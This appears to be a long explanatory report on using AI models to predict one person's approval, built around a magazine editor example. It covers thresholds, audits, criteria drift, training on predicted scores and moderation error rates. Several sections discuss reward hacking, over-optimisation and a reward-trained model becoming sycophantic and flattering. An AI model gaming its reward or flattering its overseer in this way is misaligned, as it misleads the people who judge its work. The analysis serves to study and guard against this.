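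Asking questions can also make results worse. A language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions scored below the no-question average in three of the four areas. In the fourth, mathematics, it asked every user the same questions.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, by Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), takes into account the poor answers people see while the system learns. Simulated students each asked 24 questions and chose between two answers in different teaching styles. The system started with no data and used completed sessions to make a better first guess about the next student. This reduced the avoidable loss from unsuitable answers by 23% to 26% compared with learning about each student separately. Choosing pairs partly for what they would reveal about the student made no significant difference compared with showing the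 two answers the student would probably like best.

The system uses other students' choices only while they improve its predictions. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, removing this safeguard made the loss 13% higher than learning each student's preferences separately. A model predicting the approval of an editor with unusual taste would need a similar safeguard. The study's only human judgements came from two of the researchers. They judged 204 comparisons to check the simulated students, and agreed with each other on 69.6%.

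### Deciding only the clear cases

A model abstains when it hands a case to a human instead of deciding it. Our magazine's model can do this by passing the essay on to the editor, so only rejections need a confidence threshold. In the invented counts from the first section, the model rejected 780 essays, 40 of them wrongly. Suppose the rejections it is more confident in are more often right, as follows.

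| Confidence needed to reject | Essays rejected | Wrongly blocked | Extra essays for her to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 740 | 31 | 40 |
| 90% | 640 | 16 | 140 |
| 98% | 400 | 4 | 380 |

A threshold of 90% recovers 24 good essays but means reading 140 more. Raising it to 98% recovers another 12 but means reading a further 240. If she used her whole allowance of 60 extra essays on reading, leaving nothing for questions or checks, she could set the threshold a little above 80%.

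All this depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, those 140 essays would contain about seven good ones instead of 24. A model that is overconfident in every case does less damage if its confidence still ranks the cases correctly, as it partly did in the publication-record study. The magazine can then find a suitable threshold by comparing the model's predictions with her verdicts.

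### An early result on personal judgements

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested whether a model's stated certainty indicates when it can reliably predict a particular person's choices. They gave the model a persona and two possible answers, then asked it to predict which answer the person had chosen and rate its certainty from 1 to 100. GPT-4 chose correctly about 73% of the time on PRISM and 63% on a set of American survey questions. When the researchers kept only high-certainty predictions, using a threshold of 80, accuracy rose to about 90% on PRISM and 80% on the survey questions, but only 12% of the PRISM cases and 16% of the survey questions remained.

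The PRISM cases where GPT-4 was highly certain may have been those where personal taste mattered least. When GPT-4 was given only the person's religion, it was still highly certain about 92 cases, compared with 120 for the full profile, and it was right on 88% of the 92. Most people would probably have preferred the same reply in those cases. On the survey questions, GPT-4 did become less certain with less information. Reducing the profile to religion cut the number of highly certain predictions from 480 to 10.

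The same threshold was useless for some other models. GPT-3.5's certainty was high on 97% of the survey questions, and its answers to those were no more accurate than its answers to the rest. Command R+'s certainty was high on two questions out of roughly 3,000.

People did about as well as GPT-4 at this kind of prediction. On 300 of the survey questions, a majority vote of three crowd workers who read the same personas was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time.

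### Later work on confidence

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) lets the user set a required level of agreement with humans, and the system decides only the cases where it can meet that level. It tries cheaper models first and passes harder cases to stronger ones. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of cases. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first draws up a shortlist that very probably contains the human's favourite, then picks one answer only if it can certify the choice. An editor with one slot left might find a shortlist of three essays more useful than an abstention.

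Such guarantees need human verdicts on cases like the new ones. If the editor read 100 essays chosen at random from those the model was confident enough to reject, and agreed with every rejection, she could be 95% sure that fewer than about 3% of such rejections were wrong (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The figure would no longer apply if the submissions or her standards changed.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna legal questions, some of which had no correct option. In 60% of those cases, the model picked an option anyway, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Making it abstain when its stated confidence was below 90% removed many of these wrong picks, but the researchers note that finding such a threshold takes labelled data.

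In other tests, confidence didn't even rank the cases correctly. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die's bias, and 15 when it contained strong information and the predictions were almost exact. The model may have been rating how sensible its guess was, but a system that sent the low-confidence cases to a human would have done no better than choosing at random.

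Personal reward models can also estimate their own uncertainty. The method from Lee and colleagues moves its predictions towards 50% when it has little evidence about a rater, and its probabilities were better calibrated than a standard model's in most tests. But even a good deal of information about someone may not be enough to predict what they will like. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models were given the papers of a research assistant's real users, along with six examples, and tried to predict which parts of its output those users had liked. They did no better than always giving the more common answer.

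### Cases the model doesn't know and cases nobody can settle

A prediction of 50% can mean that the model has too little information about an essay, or that the editor herself is equally likely to approve or reject it. More verdicts help only in the first case. Lail separated the two cases using 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When the system could send a tenth of the pairs for more labels, choosing those with the weakest evidence reduced the error by 83% more than choosing those with the most uncertain predictions. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well.

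For the magazine, this suggests asking her first about the kinds of essay she has rarely judged, then about another borderline memoir. But when a borderline memoir arrives, it still has to go to her, because her verdict decides whether the magazine publishes it, even though it may do little to improve the model.

### Seeing only one pile

The editor never sees the good essays that the model blocks, while a brand manager who reviews only flagged posts misses the ones the system wrongly passed. Retraining on such feedback can entrench mistakes. If the model rejects every essay with a closing moral, it will get no evidence against that rule, because the editor will never see the one she would have loved.

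The remedy is to have the stakeholder judge a random sample from whichever pile she doesn't normally see, or from both if she sees neither. Mixing the samples and hiding the model's verdicts helps keep those verdicts from influencing hers. The sample has to be random because a sample of low-confidence cases would miss the errors the model made with high confidence.

Suppose she reads 60 of the 780 rejected essays and wants three of them. Each sampled essay stands for 13, so the model probably blocked about 39 essays she would have wanted. The estimated error rate of 5% has a margin of error of more than five percentage points. Combining samples from four issues with the same results would reduce the margin to just under three points. When the magazine retrains the model, it should count each sampled essay 13 times, or rejected essays will have too little influence.

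Auditing only the accepted items, or only the rejected ones, can lead to the wrong conclusion about the others. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports that human reviewers at Amazon accepted 97.2% of 150,000 model-written ads. A check on a sample of their decisions found mistakes in 29% of the rejections and only 3% of the acceptances. If those rates held for all the ads, the reviewers wrongly accepted about 4,400 and correctly rejected about 3,000, so they missed more bad ads than they caught. Someone who looked only at the rejections would think the reviewers were too strict.

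### Criteria that change as she reads

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people need criteria to grade a model's outputs but discover many of those criteria by grading. The paper calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine professionals who work with language models graded a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. They used a tool that suggested criteria, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and built automatic checks to match those grades.

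Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, while others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of the latter first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was good enough if most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A model trained on those grades would learn a standard that the participant had already abandoned.

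A study of nine people doing one unfamiliar task can't show how much an experienced editor's criteria would drift. She may have settled views on ordinary essays but none on essays written with AI. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle completely even with more time, because criteria depend partly on what people are judging.

One remedy is to let her read a varied sample before she writes any rules. One participant suggested at least 20 outputs. She should then recheck her early verdicts, and a program can pick out the ones most worth rereading. In *Policy by Example* (Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues, 2017), eight expert users specified which of their own data an app could share. They found five times as many errors when the system asked them to recheck decisions that clashed with their decisions on similar cases as when they reviewed the list themselves. The system should ask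 her about a clash rather than correct the verdict automatically, because the clash may be a deliberate exception, like the essay addressed to a dead brother.

### Rules that change without notice

Sometimes the editor deliberately changes her standard and forgets to tell anyone. A falling rate of agreement in the random audits may be a sign of this, but it could also mean that writers have started sending different essays. She could check by judging the same ten old essays again with every issue. Several reversed verdicts would suggest that her standard has changed.

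One or two reversals are normal. If she repeats her verdicts 85% of the time, as in the second section's example, four or more reversals out of ten would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. Someone should then ask her what has changed, update the guide and relabel the precedents it affects. Dating every decision makes those precedents easier to find. The test will miss a new rule that applies to none of the ten essays, and it will work less well if she remembers her earlier verdicts.

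Liu and colleagues at Amazon automated part of this process. Their system sends a small, representative sample of ads to human reviewers. A stronger model then compares the reviewers' verdicts with the automatic ones and proposes changes to the evaluation prompt. This repeats until the prompt stabilizes, and an expert checks the final version. Liu and colleagues found the proposals useful but concluded that people still had to set thresholds and approve the revisions. The system can learn a new rule only after the reviewers have started applying it.

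### Asking experts about disputed cases

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how best to use a few hours of expert time to improve a codebook, a written guide to labelling. Two education experts had spent six months developing one for 29 things that tutors do in lessons. The researchers had six language models apply its earliest version to 6,595 tutor remarks. They then used the remarks on which the models disagreed to collect three kinds of advice from the same experts, which a language model used to revise the codebook.

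| Codebook | Hours per expert for the revision | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | None | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about unclear rules | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | About 300 (whole project) | 57.8% |

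Editing the model's revisions probably failed because the model had written them without information about which side of each disputed boundary the experts favoured. When the experts labelled cases themselves, they didn't see the models' answers, and their reasons included information the model couldn't have inferred. Most of the improvement was on the labels where the models' answers had differed most.

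Comparing three hours of the experts' advice with their own 300-hour version is unfair, because they had already finished the long project when they gave the advice and brought six months of learning to it. They also did the labelling task last, after practising on the other two. A new editor with the same three hours might gain less. Still, for an editor who already knows what she wants, judging 60 disputed essays and explaining each judgment in a sentence looks like a better use of time than correcting a guide that a model has drafted.

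When the standard is subjective, disagreement between models is a weaker guide to where her help is needed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three human raters. On a fairly objective measure of task quality, agreement between models and humans was 88% as high as agreement among the humans. On two subjective measures, it was 58% and 66% as high. Comparing models also can't reveal a dislike that they all miss, as the third section noted, so part of her budget should still go to essays picked at random.

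## Training a writing model on predicted approval

So far the magazine has used its predictor of the editor's approval to judge other people's essays. It could also use the predictor to improve its model that drafts replies to contributors. If it chooses drafts or trains the model by the predictor's scores, it will favour the drafts that the predictor overrates. With essays, the writers don't know the scores, so overrated ones reach the editor more or less by accident.

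### Three ways to use the score

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N drafts, the predictor scores them, and a program sends the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the writing model. In preference fine-tuning, the developer pairs high-scoring drafts with low-scoring ones and trains the model to make the higher-scoring draft in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new drafts, and each round of training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

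Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If r is the predicted approval of reply y to message x, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to that reply, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, use the known solution to this kind of problem, in which the trained model's probability for each reply is proportional to

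π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose one in 1,000 replies from the original model calls the contributor the magazine's favourite writer, and the predictor wrongly scores such replies 8 points above all the others. Only 1.6% of 16-draft batches would contain one. But with β = 1, full training multiplies the odds of such a reply by e^8, or about 2,981, so the trained model would write one about 75% of the time.

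Best-of-N selection is safer in this respect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it can return only drafts the original model could already write, and cites a limit of log N − (N − 1)/N on how far it can drift from that model. The limit is 1.84 for 16 drafts, while the trained model in the example has drifted by 4.6 on the same measure.

### Why the winning draft is overrated

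Suppose each draft's score is its true approval plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14.1 points (√(10² + 10²)). The highest-scoring of 16 drafts is on average 1.77 standard deviations, or about 25 points, above the mean. Only half of the variance in scores comes from true approval, so on average only about 12.5 points of that lead are real. The other 12.5 are error, even though the expected average error over all 16 drafts is zero.

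This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the general formula, which for this example is

overrating of the winner = (1 − h²) × σ × M

where h² is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true approval, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and M is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

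| Standard deviation of the error | Number of drafts | Winner's predicted lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 16 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 |
| 20 | 16 | 39.5 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 100 | 56.1 | 11.2 |

A less accurate predictor produces a larger predicted lead but a smaller true lead, so the worst predictor looks like the best if you compare only the predicted scores.

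More drafts still help in this example because the scoring errors are unrelated to quality. The winning draft's true lead is proportional to the correlation between the scores and true approval, so if that correlation is negative, more drafts make the result worse. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that scores from reward models trained on human ratings of personalised replies had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. At roughly that correlation, choosing from 16 drafts would gain about 5 of the 17.7 points available.

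A decent overall correlation can also hide errors at the top of the range. In one experiment, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) corrupted only a reward model's highest scores. The more responses best-of-N had to choose from, the more likely it was to pick one of the overrated ones.

### When training goes on too long

During training, a writing model can learn the reward model's quirks instead of the intended quality. Researchers have known about this problem, called over-optimisation, for years. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces an early graph by Leo Gao and others that compares scores from the reward model used in training with scores from a separate reference model. The gap between the two sets of scores shows over-optimisation.

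Recent reward models have the same problem. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model's independent quality rating rose to 803 during reinforcement learning and then fell to 501. By that point, a model trained with a judge that had no special training for the task had reached 542. If the ratings follow the Elo formula used in chess, the final model would win only about 15% of comparisons against the version at its peak. In another experiment in the paper, the judge with the best test accuracy wasn't necessarily the best one to train on.

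### Personal reward models

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) tested best-of-N selection with reward models for individual people. A language model saw some of a person's earlier writing and produced up to 30 candidates for a new text, such as a headline or a product review. The researchers measured quality by word overlap with the text the person had actually written, so the results concern imitation rather than approval.

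For titles of academic papers, a reward model trained on everyone's data did no better than a random pick. For 46% of the papers, it tended to give worse titles higher scores. With a separate reward model for each person, the figure was 37%. For product reviews, the separate models did worse overall than the shared model, and a quarter of them gave nearly the same score to every candidate.

Zhang and He got much better results by training each personal model to predict its own uncertainty too. If an example's true score is s, the prediction is m and the predicted variance is v, the penalty is

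½ log v + (s − m)² / (2v)

The model can raise v for examples it can't fit, which stops them from distorting its other predictions. Choosing from 30 candidates then gave 51% to 84% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

The method needed a lot of data from each person. On headlines, the model with all the data reached an overlap of 0.179. With only a tenth of each person's data, overlap was 0.134 for the best of 5 candidates and 0.130 for the best of 30, compared with about 0.128 for a random pick. The study used the people with the longest records, so our editor, who has given only a few ratings, is probably closer to the reduced version.

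In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) chose from 64 candidates on nine datasets and measured overlap with the person's own text. General reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain. On three datasets of long answers, these models did no better than picking a candidate at random. They tended to pick text that was good in general but wrong for that person.

A small selector model trained on overlap scores did better on all nine datasets, but not because it had learned individual tastes. On the three datasets that allowed the test, giving the selector another person's information made almost no difference. The writing model had been given each person's profile, so the candidates were already tailored to that person. The magazine may therefore gain more by giving its writing model the editor's criteria than by adding a personal predictor afterwards.

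Tests with human judges are more encouraging, though they measured writing quality in general. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them. A language model then wrote 20 revisions of each of 100 new drafts. Nine professional writers ranked the highest-scoring revision, a random revision and the original draft from best to worst, and the average ranks were 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26. When two texts' scores differed by at most half a point on the reward model's ten-point scale, a writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time. This rose to 80% when the scores differed by more than three points. A program could therefore keep the original draft unless a revision scores clearly higher.

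*P-GenRM* (2026) trains writing models on a personal reward model, using preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But three language models rated the resulting writing, so the test doesn't show whether the users themselves would have liked it.

### An editor who never sees the replies

Someone who uses a chatbot every day will notice if its answers get stranger. But our editor doesn't see the replies to contributors, and the contributors don't know what she wanted. Predicted approval can rise whether the replies get better or worse, so the magazine can't tell which is happening if it tracks nothing else.

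The predictor makes larger errors when it has few of her ratings, which adds to the problem. Reward hacking means earning high scores without the quality they stand for. Cai and colleagues, whose meta-learning method appeared in the sixth section, warn that these larger errors may make it worse with personal reward models, though they did not measure this.

Some remedies rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-N picks a draft at random but gives higher-scoring drafts better odds, so one inflated score doesn't decide the result. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that this helped only modestly in models that control robots. Another remedy lowers a draft's score when that score is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for this, but in Zhang and He's tests, subtracting the predicted uncertainty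 never beat using the score alone.

The magazine could also show the editor replies from the old and new models to the same 50 messages, in random order and without labels. The share of new replies she prefers would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect serious drift. This is a better check than comparing the scores with those of a second predictor, as in the early graph, if both predictors learned from the same few ratings, because they will share many errors.

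### Learning from her corrections

If the editor does read some of the drafts, she can correct them, for example by changing "We're thrilled to have your essay" to "Thank you for your essay". A low score would show only that something was wrong, but her correction also shows what she wanted instead. A program can measure her effort by edit distance, the smallest number of words that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The edit distance in this example is four.

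*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a framework for learning from a user's edits, and a method called CIPHER. In its main version, CIPHER finds the five past documents most like the new one and retrieves the preferences it inferred from the user's edits to them. A language model combines these into one description and writes a draft to fit it. If the user changes very little, CIPHER stores the same description for next time. Otherwise, it prompts the language model to infer a preference that would explain the edits and stores the result. The writing model's parameters stay the same, and the user could read and correct the stored descriptions.

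GPT-4 simulated the user in a test with 200 documents for each task. Its hidden preferences varied with the type of document. For example, it preferred bullet points for Wikipedia articles and playful storytelling for news. CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a model that learned nothing. Methods that inferred a single preference for all documents produced summaries that needed more editing than that model's. A single preference could also fail an editor who wants brisk replies to publicists and gentle ones to first-time writers.

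The evidence from human judges is limited. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries for quality, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best rival's for 11 of the pairs. *PREDICT* (2024), which presents a later method, criticises the test because some of the hidden preferences, such as one for clear writing, describe what language models do anyway.

Misra and colleagues used edits to fine-tune the writing model itself. A developer can train the model to reproduce the edited text, or to prefer it to the original draft. Reproducing the edited text makes sense if the user fixes everything. If she fixes only the worst sentence, the edited text may still be far from what she wants, but it is better than the draft, so the preference still holds. Reinforcement learning could also train the model to reduce edit distance, but the researchers didn't test this.

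The next table shows how much a simulated user still had to edit after training, measured as edit distance divided by draft length. Lower is better. During training, the user made either full or partial corrections.

| Training | Summaries, full | Summaries, partial | Emails, full | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reproduce the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
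| Prefer the edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Combining the two methods helped greatly with summaries but not with emails, and preference training alone once did worse than no training. Both kinds of preference-based training tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. The researchers also used 10,000 edited emails and 20,000 edited summaries, far more than one editor could supply. Storing written preferences, as CIPHER does, seems more practical for a magazine.

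### Guessing the correction in advance

A writing model could save the editor work by predicting her corrections and making them itself. Kikuta (November 2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, tested whether models can anticipate what chatbot users will ask for. The test set contained 1,136 real conversations in which ChatGPT produced something, such as code or an email, and the user then requested a change. Each model read the conversation before the request and made five guesses at what the user would ask for. A guess counted only if it covered everything the user requested.

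The share of cases with at least one correct guess ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 47% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Five popular stock requests, including one for a shorter version, matched in 17% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 57% of cases where the request added no new information, but only 18% where it did, as when one user wanted an email to mention a regular Monday meeting that hadn't come up in the conversation.

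Kikuta also trained a separate model to hide suggestions that were probably wrong. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate to 62%, but suggestions then appeared in only 28% of cases.

This suggests that a model at the magazine could shorten a rambling reply before the editor asks, but would rarely guess that she wants to mention last week's phone call with the contributor. The study also provides little evidence about approval, because every user in it had asked for a change. A model could do well on this test and still be unable to recognise a draft that needs no changes.

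### Approval and the standard

In matters of taste, the editor's verdict is the standard, but a draft she approves can still fall short of it, because her verdict in a quick rating session may differ from the one she would give on reflection. A reply that mentions "our editor's famously sharp eye" might please her when she rates it, but she would be embarrassed to learn that 300 contributors had received it. The predictor may also get both verdicts wrong.

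*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a model trained to exploit a reward for computer code also became more sycophantic, though it wasn't directly rewarded for sycophancy. The result doesn't show how often a model trained on one person's approval would start to flatter that person.

A predictor can also reward surface features that tend to accompany good writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested a program that detects AI-written text on pairs of texts, most of which experts had compared for quality. It picked the better text 65% of the time, slightly more often than any of the language models that had no special training for the task. When people had written both texts, it was right only 47% of the time. A writing model trained on the detector's scores would learn to sound less like AI without necessarily writing better.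 Reward models can also pick up people's bias toward longer answers, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* notes.

Bland drafts are a particular risk when a model is trained to reduce a busy editor's edits, because a dull reply that breaks no rule gives her nothing to correct. The studies by Zhang and He and by Ma, Zhang and Zhao measured overlap with each person's own text, so they can't show whether selection made the writing blander.

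Repetition is even harder to catch, because the predictor scores one reply at a time. A joke about the weather that is charming once may be tiresome when it appears in 200 replies. The editor would notice this only if she read many replies together, so she should spend some of her checking time reading them in batches of about twenty.

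## How often enforcement wrongly blocks and wrongly passes

A magazine that uses a model to enforce its editor's taste can't tell from published error rates alone how often the model will be wrong, because the same checker can look excellent or nearly useless depending on how much of the work it checks is bad.

Suppose the magazine also prints readers' letters on its website. It receives 10,000 a year, and the editor would reject 500 of them. A checker catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

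| | Editor would reject | Editor would approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects | 400 | 475 (wrongly blocked) | 875 |
| Checker passes | 100 (wrongly passed) | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The checker rejects one good letter in 20, but only 46% of its rejections (400 out of 875) are correct. Good letters outnumber bad ones 19 to 1, so even this small error rate produces 475 wrong rejections.

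If b is the share of items that are bad, c is the share of bad items that the checker catches, and f is the share of good items that it wrongly flags, then

share of rejections that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

For the magazine's essays, b is 0.8 because the editor would reject four in five. With the same c and f, she would agree with more than 98% of the checker's rejections, but she would reject 46% of the essays it passed.

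The 475 blocked letters are 5% of the good letters and 54% of the rejections. People report both kinds of percentage, and confusing them here would produce an error of about a factor of ten. In the Bluesky test from the fourth section, 45% of Gemini's flags on random posts were wrong, but it flagged only about 1.5% of the safe posts.

### Where to set the threshold

The next table shows how moving the checker's cut-off score would change the results for the 10,000 letters, assuming that the scores of good and bad letters follow separate bell curves of equal width. The curves are placed so that the second row matches the example above.

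| Share of good letters blocked | Good letters blocked | Bad letters passed | Total mistakes | Total cost if a bad letter costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,425 | 37 | 1,462 | 1,795 |
| 5% | 475 | 100 | 575 | 1,475 |
| 2% | 190 | 166 | 356 | 1,850 |
| 1% | 95 | 218 | 313 | 2,275 |
| None (no checker) | 0 | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |

If rejecting a good letter is as bad as printing a bad one, the original checker is worse than no checker, and the magazine should use a much stricter test before rejecting anything. If printing a bad letter is ten times as bad, the original threshold is the best in the table.

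The same reasoning gives a rule for a single item. If the editor would reject it with probability p, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_pass. The checker should therefore reject only if

p > C_block / (C_block + C_pass)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and if a wrong pass is ten times as bad as a wrong block, it is about 9%. An editor might rather read 19 bad essays than lose a good one, which puts the threshold at 95%. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and those from the fifth section's fine-tuned model for management papers were off by 36 percentage points on average. A wrong flag does less harm if the checker hands doubtful items to a human, because the result is a few minutes of extra reading instead of the loss of a good letter.

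### What moderators overturned on Reddit

Most studies use a stand-in for the stakeholder's verdict, but Reddit's moderation logs record the real one. Volunteers run each Reddit community by its own rules, often with the help of bots. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of logs from 24 communities. The logs contain 4,272,178 decisions to approve or remove a post or comment, made by 783 people and 67 bots. The bots made 44.1% of them.

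The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on it. They treated the last action as the correct one. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of all actions.

In disputes, bots mostly erred towards removal. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the item 95.49% of the time, compared with 31.33% when a human acted first. In 93.46% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human, the bot removed the item and a human then approved it.

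Humans left at least two thirds of the bots' decisions standing, though perhaps nobody looked at many of them. The bots took about 1.9 million actions, while all the disputed cases contain only about 578,000, including the humans' own. The disputes therefore don't show that most of the bots' removals were wrong.

Many of the overturned removals came from keyword filters. One filter for racism removed a friendly comment about body fat because it contained the word "europoor". Another filter enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren", and removed a comment containing "entrenched". But in political communities, filters removed comments like "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" just as crudely, and moderators rarely restored them.

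Disputes were more common when a decision depended on someone's intentions. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, while moderators seldom disagreed about formatting, links or spam. These figures cover only the 594,000 of 3.7 million comments with a usable reason in the log. When one human overruled another, the overruling moderator had served 51 days longer on average. A new deputy editor's verdicts may need similar correction before a model learns from them.

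Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, split evenly between disputed and undisputed cases and between approvals and removals. Each model read the comment along with the community's name, description and rules. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Type of case | Lowest and highest score among the six models |
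|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | 0.38–0.51 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.39–0.52 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.56–0.60 |

The models did no better than guessing on cases that divided human moderators. They did nearly as well on disputes involving a bot as on undisputed human decisions, probably because a human who restores a harmless comment is correcting the bot's obvious mistake.

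Even the best score, 0.61, is poor. The models didn't see the conversation around each comment, and almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the whole thread under review. No model could predict such a decision from the comment alone. The six models, which included Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 Mini, were also small or old by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence of what a 2026 model could do with the full thread.

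The study has other limits. The researchers dropped everything logged after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so the bots were largely keyword filters rather than language models. The communities had volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial. Comments that the bots wrongly passed are also hard to detect, because a bad comment that nobody noticed looks the same in the data as a good one. The study is therefore strong evidence that keyword filters remove things moderators want to keep, but it can't show how much they miss.

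### News pages that advertisers' filters block

Advertisers pay for filters that keep their ads off pages they consider unsuitable, which is partly a matter of taste. A beer company may want to avoid stories about drink-driving, and a condom maker may be happy to appear beside articles about sex that an airline would avoid. The simplest filter blocks any page that contains a word on the advertiser's list.

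Several companies have measured how often such lists block harmless news, all with a commercial interest in the result. CHEQ's *Brand Safety Blocklist Report* found that a keyword list blocked 57% of safe articles. CHEQ sells a rival kind of filter and commissioned the study itself, though it worked with the University of Baltimore's business school. The test seems to have been small, since the word that caused the most wrong blocks, "dead", caused only 14 of them. Stein's *Majority of positive LGBT content is flagged 'brand unsafe'* gives CHEQ's figures by subject, with 73% of safe stories on LGBT sites and 75% of safe history content blocked.

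Integral Ad Science (IAS) ran a similar test with Reuters. IAS sells both keyword blocking and a machine-learning filter, and would prefer that customers use the filter. AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* reports that a typical keyword list would have blocked 54% of the Reuters news pages that the machine-learning filter cleared, but only 4.27% of the lifestyle pages. One of the blocked lifestyle pages was about a film shoot and had "shot" in its address. The blocked lifestyle pages were unusually popular and carried 13.5% of that section's advertisements.

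Reuters loses money when advertisers block its pages, so both companies benefit from a high figure. Neither ran real campaigns. IAS says keyword lists alone block only 0.25% of the advertisements that pass through its platform, while the head of Reuters' digital business says most advertisers seem to use long lists. Both could be right if the lists mainly affect news, which is a small part of the web.

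The publisher VICE (2021) reported that Oracle's filter rated 93% of the pages blocked by one technology company's list as safe. This is a share of the blocked pages, like the 54% of rejections in the letters example, so it isn't comparable with CHEQ's 57%. Digiday reported that three keywords made 15% of one day's 3,000 articles at the British publisher Reach unavailable to advertisers, although Reach's own machine-learning tool rated 89% of new articles safe. If both figures describe the same articles, at least 4% of them were safe and blocked.

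In each of these tests, other software or the company's own researchers decided which pages were safe, without asking the advertisers whose lists did the blocking. An advertiser who added "fire" to a list presumably didn't mean to avoid the band Arcade Fire, but one who added "dead" may not want to appear beside even a harmless obituary.

An advertiser also has little reason to fix a list that blocks too much, because it can usually buy space on another page while the publisher loses the income. In the threshold formula, the advertiser therefore sets C_block close to zero.

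### Do the newer filters agree?

The best independent evidence on machine-learning filters is *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, an audit by Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026). Five of the six researchers work at a university, and the sixth works for DeepSee.io, which researches publisher quality. They collected ratings by IAS, DoubleVerify and Oracle for 3,219 articles on 51 news sites, and found that 44% of the articles were flagged as unsafe in some way by at least one of the three services.

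When two services rated the same article, they disagreed 23% of the time. On 89 Forbes articles that all three services had rated, they were not unanimous 42% of the time. Agreement between IAS and Oracle, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale similar to kappa.

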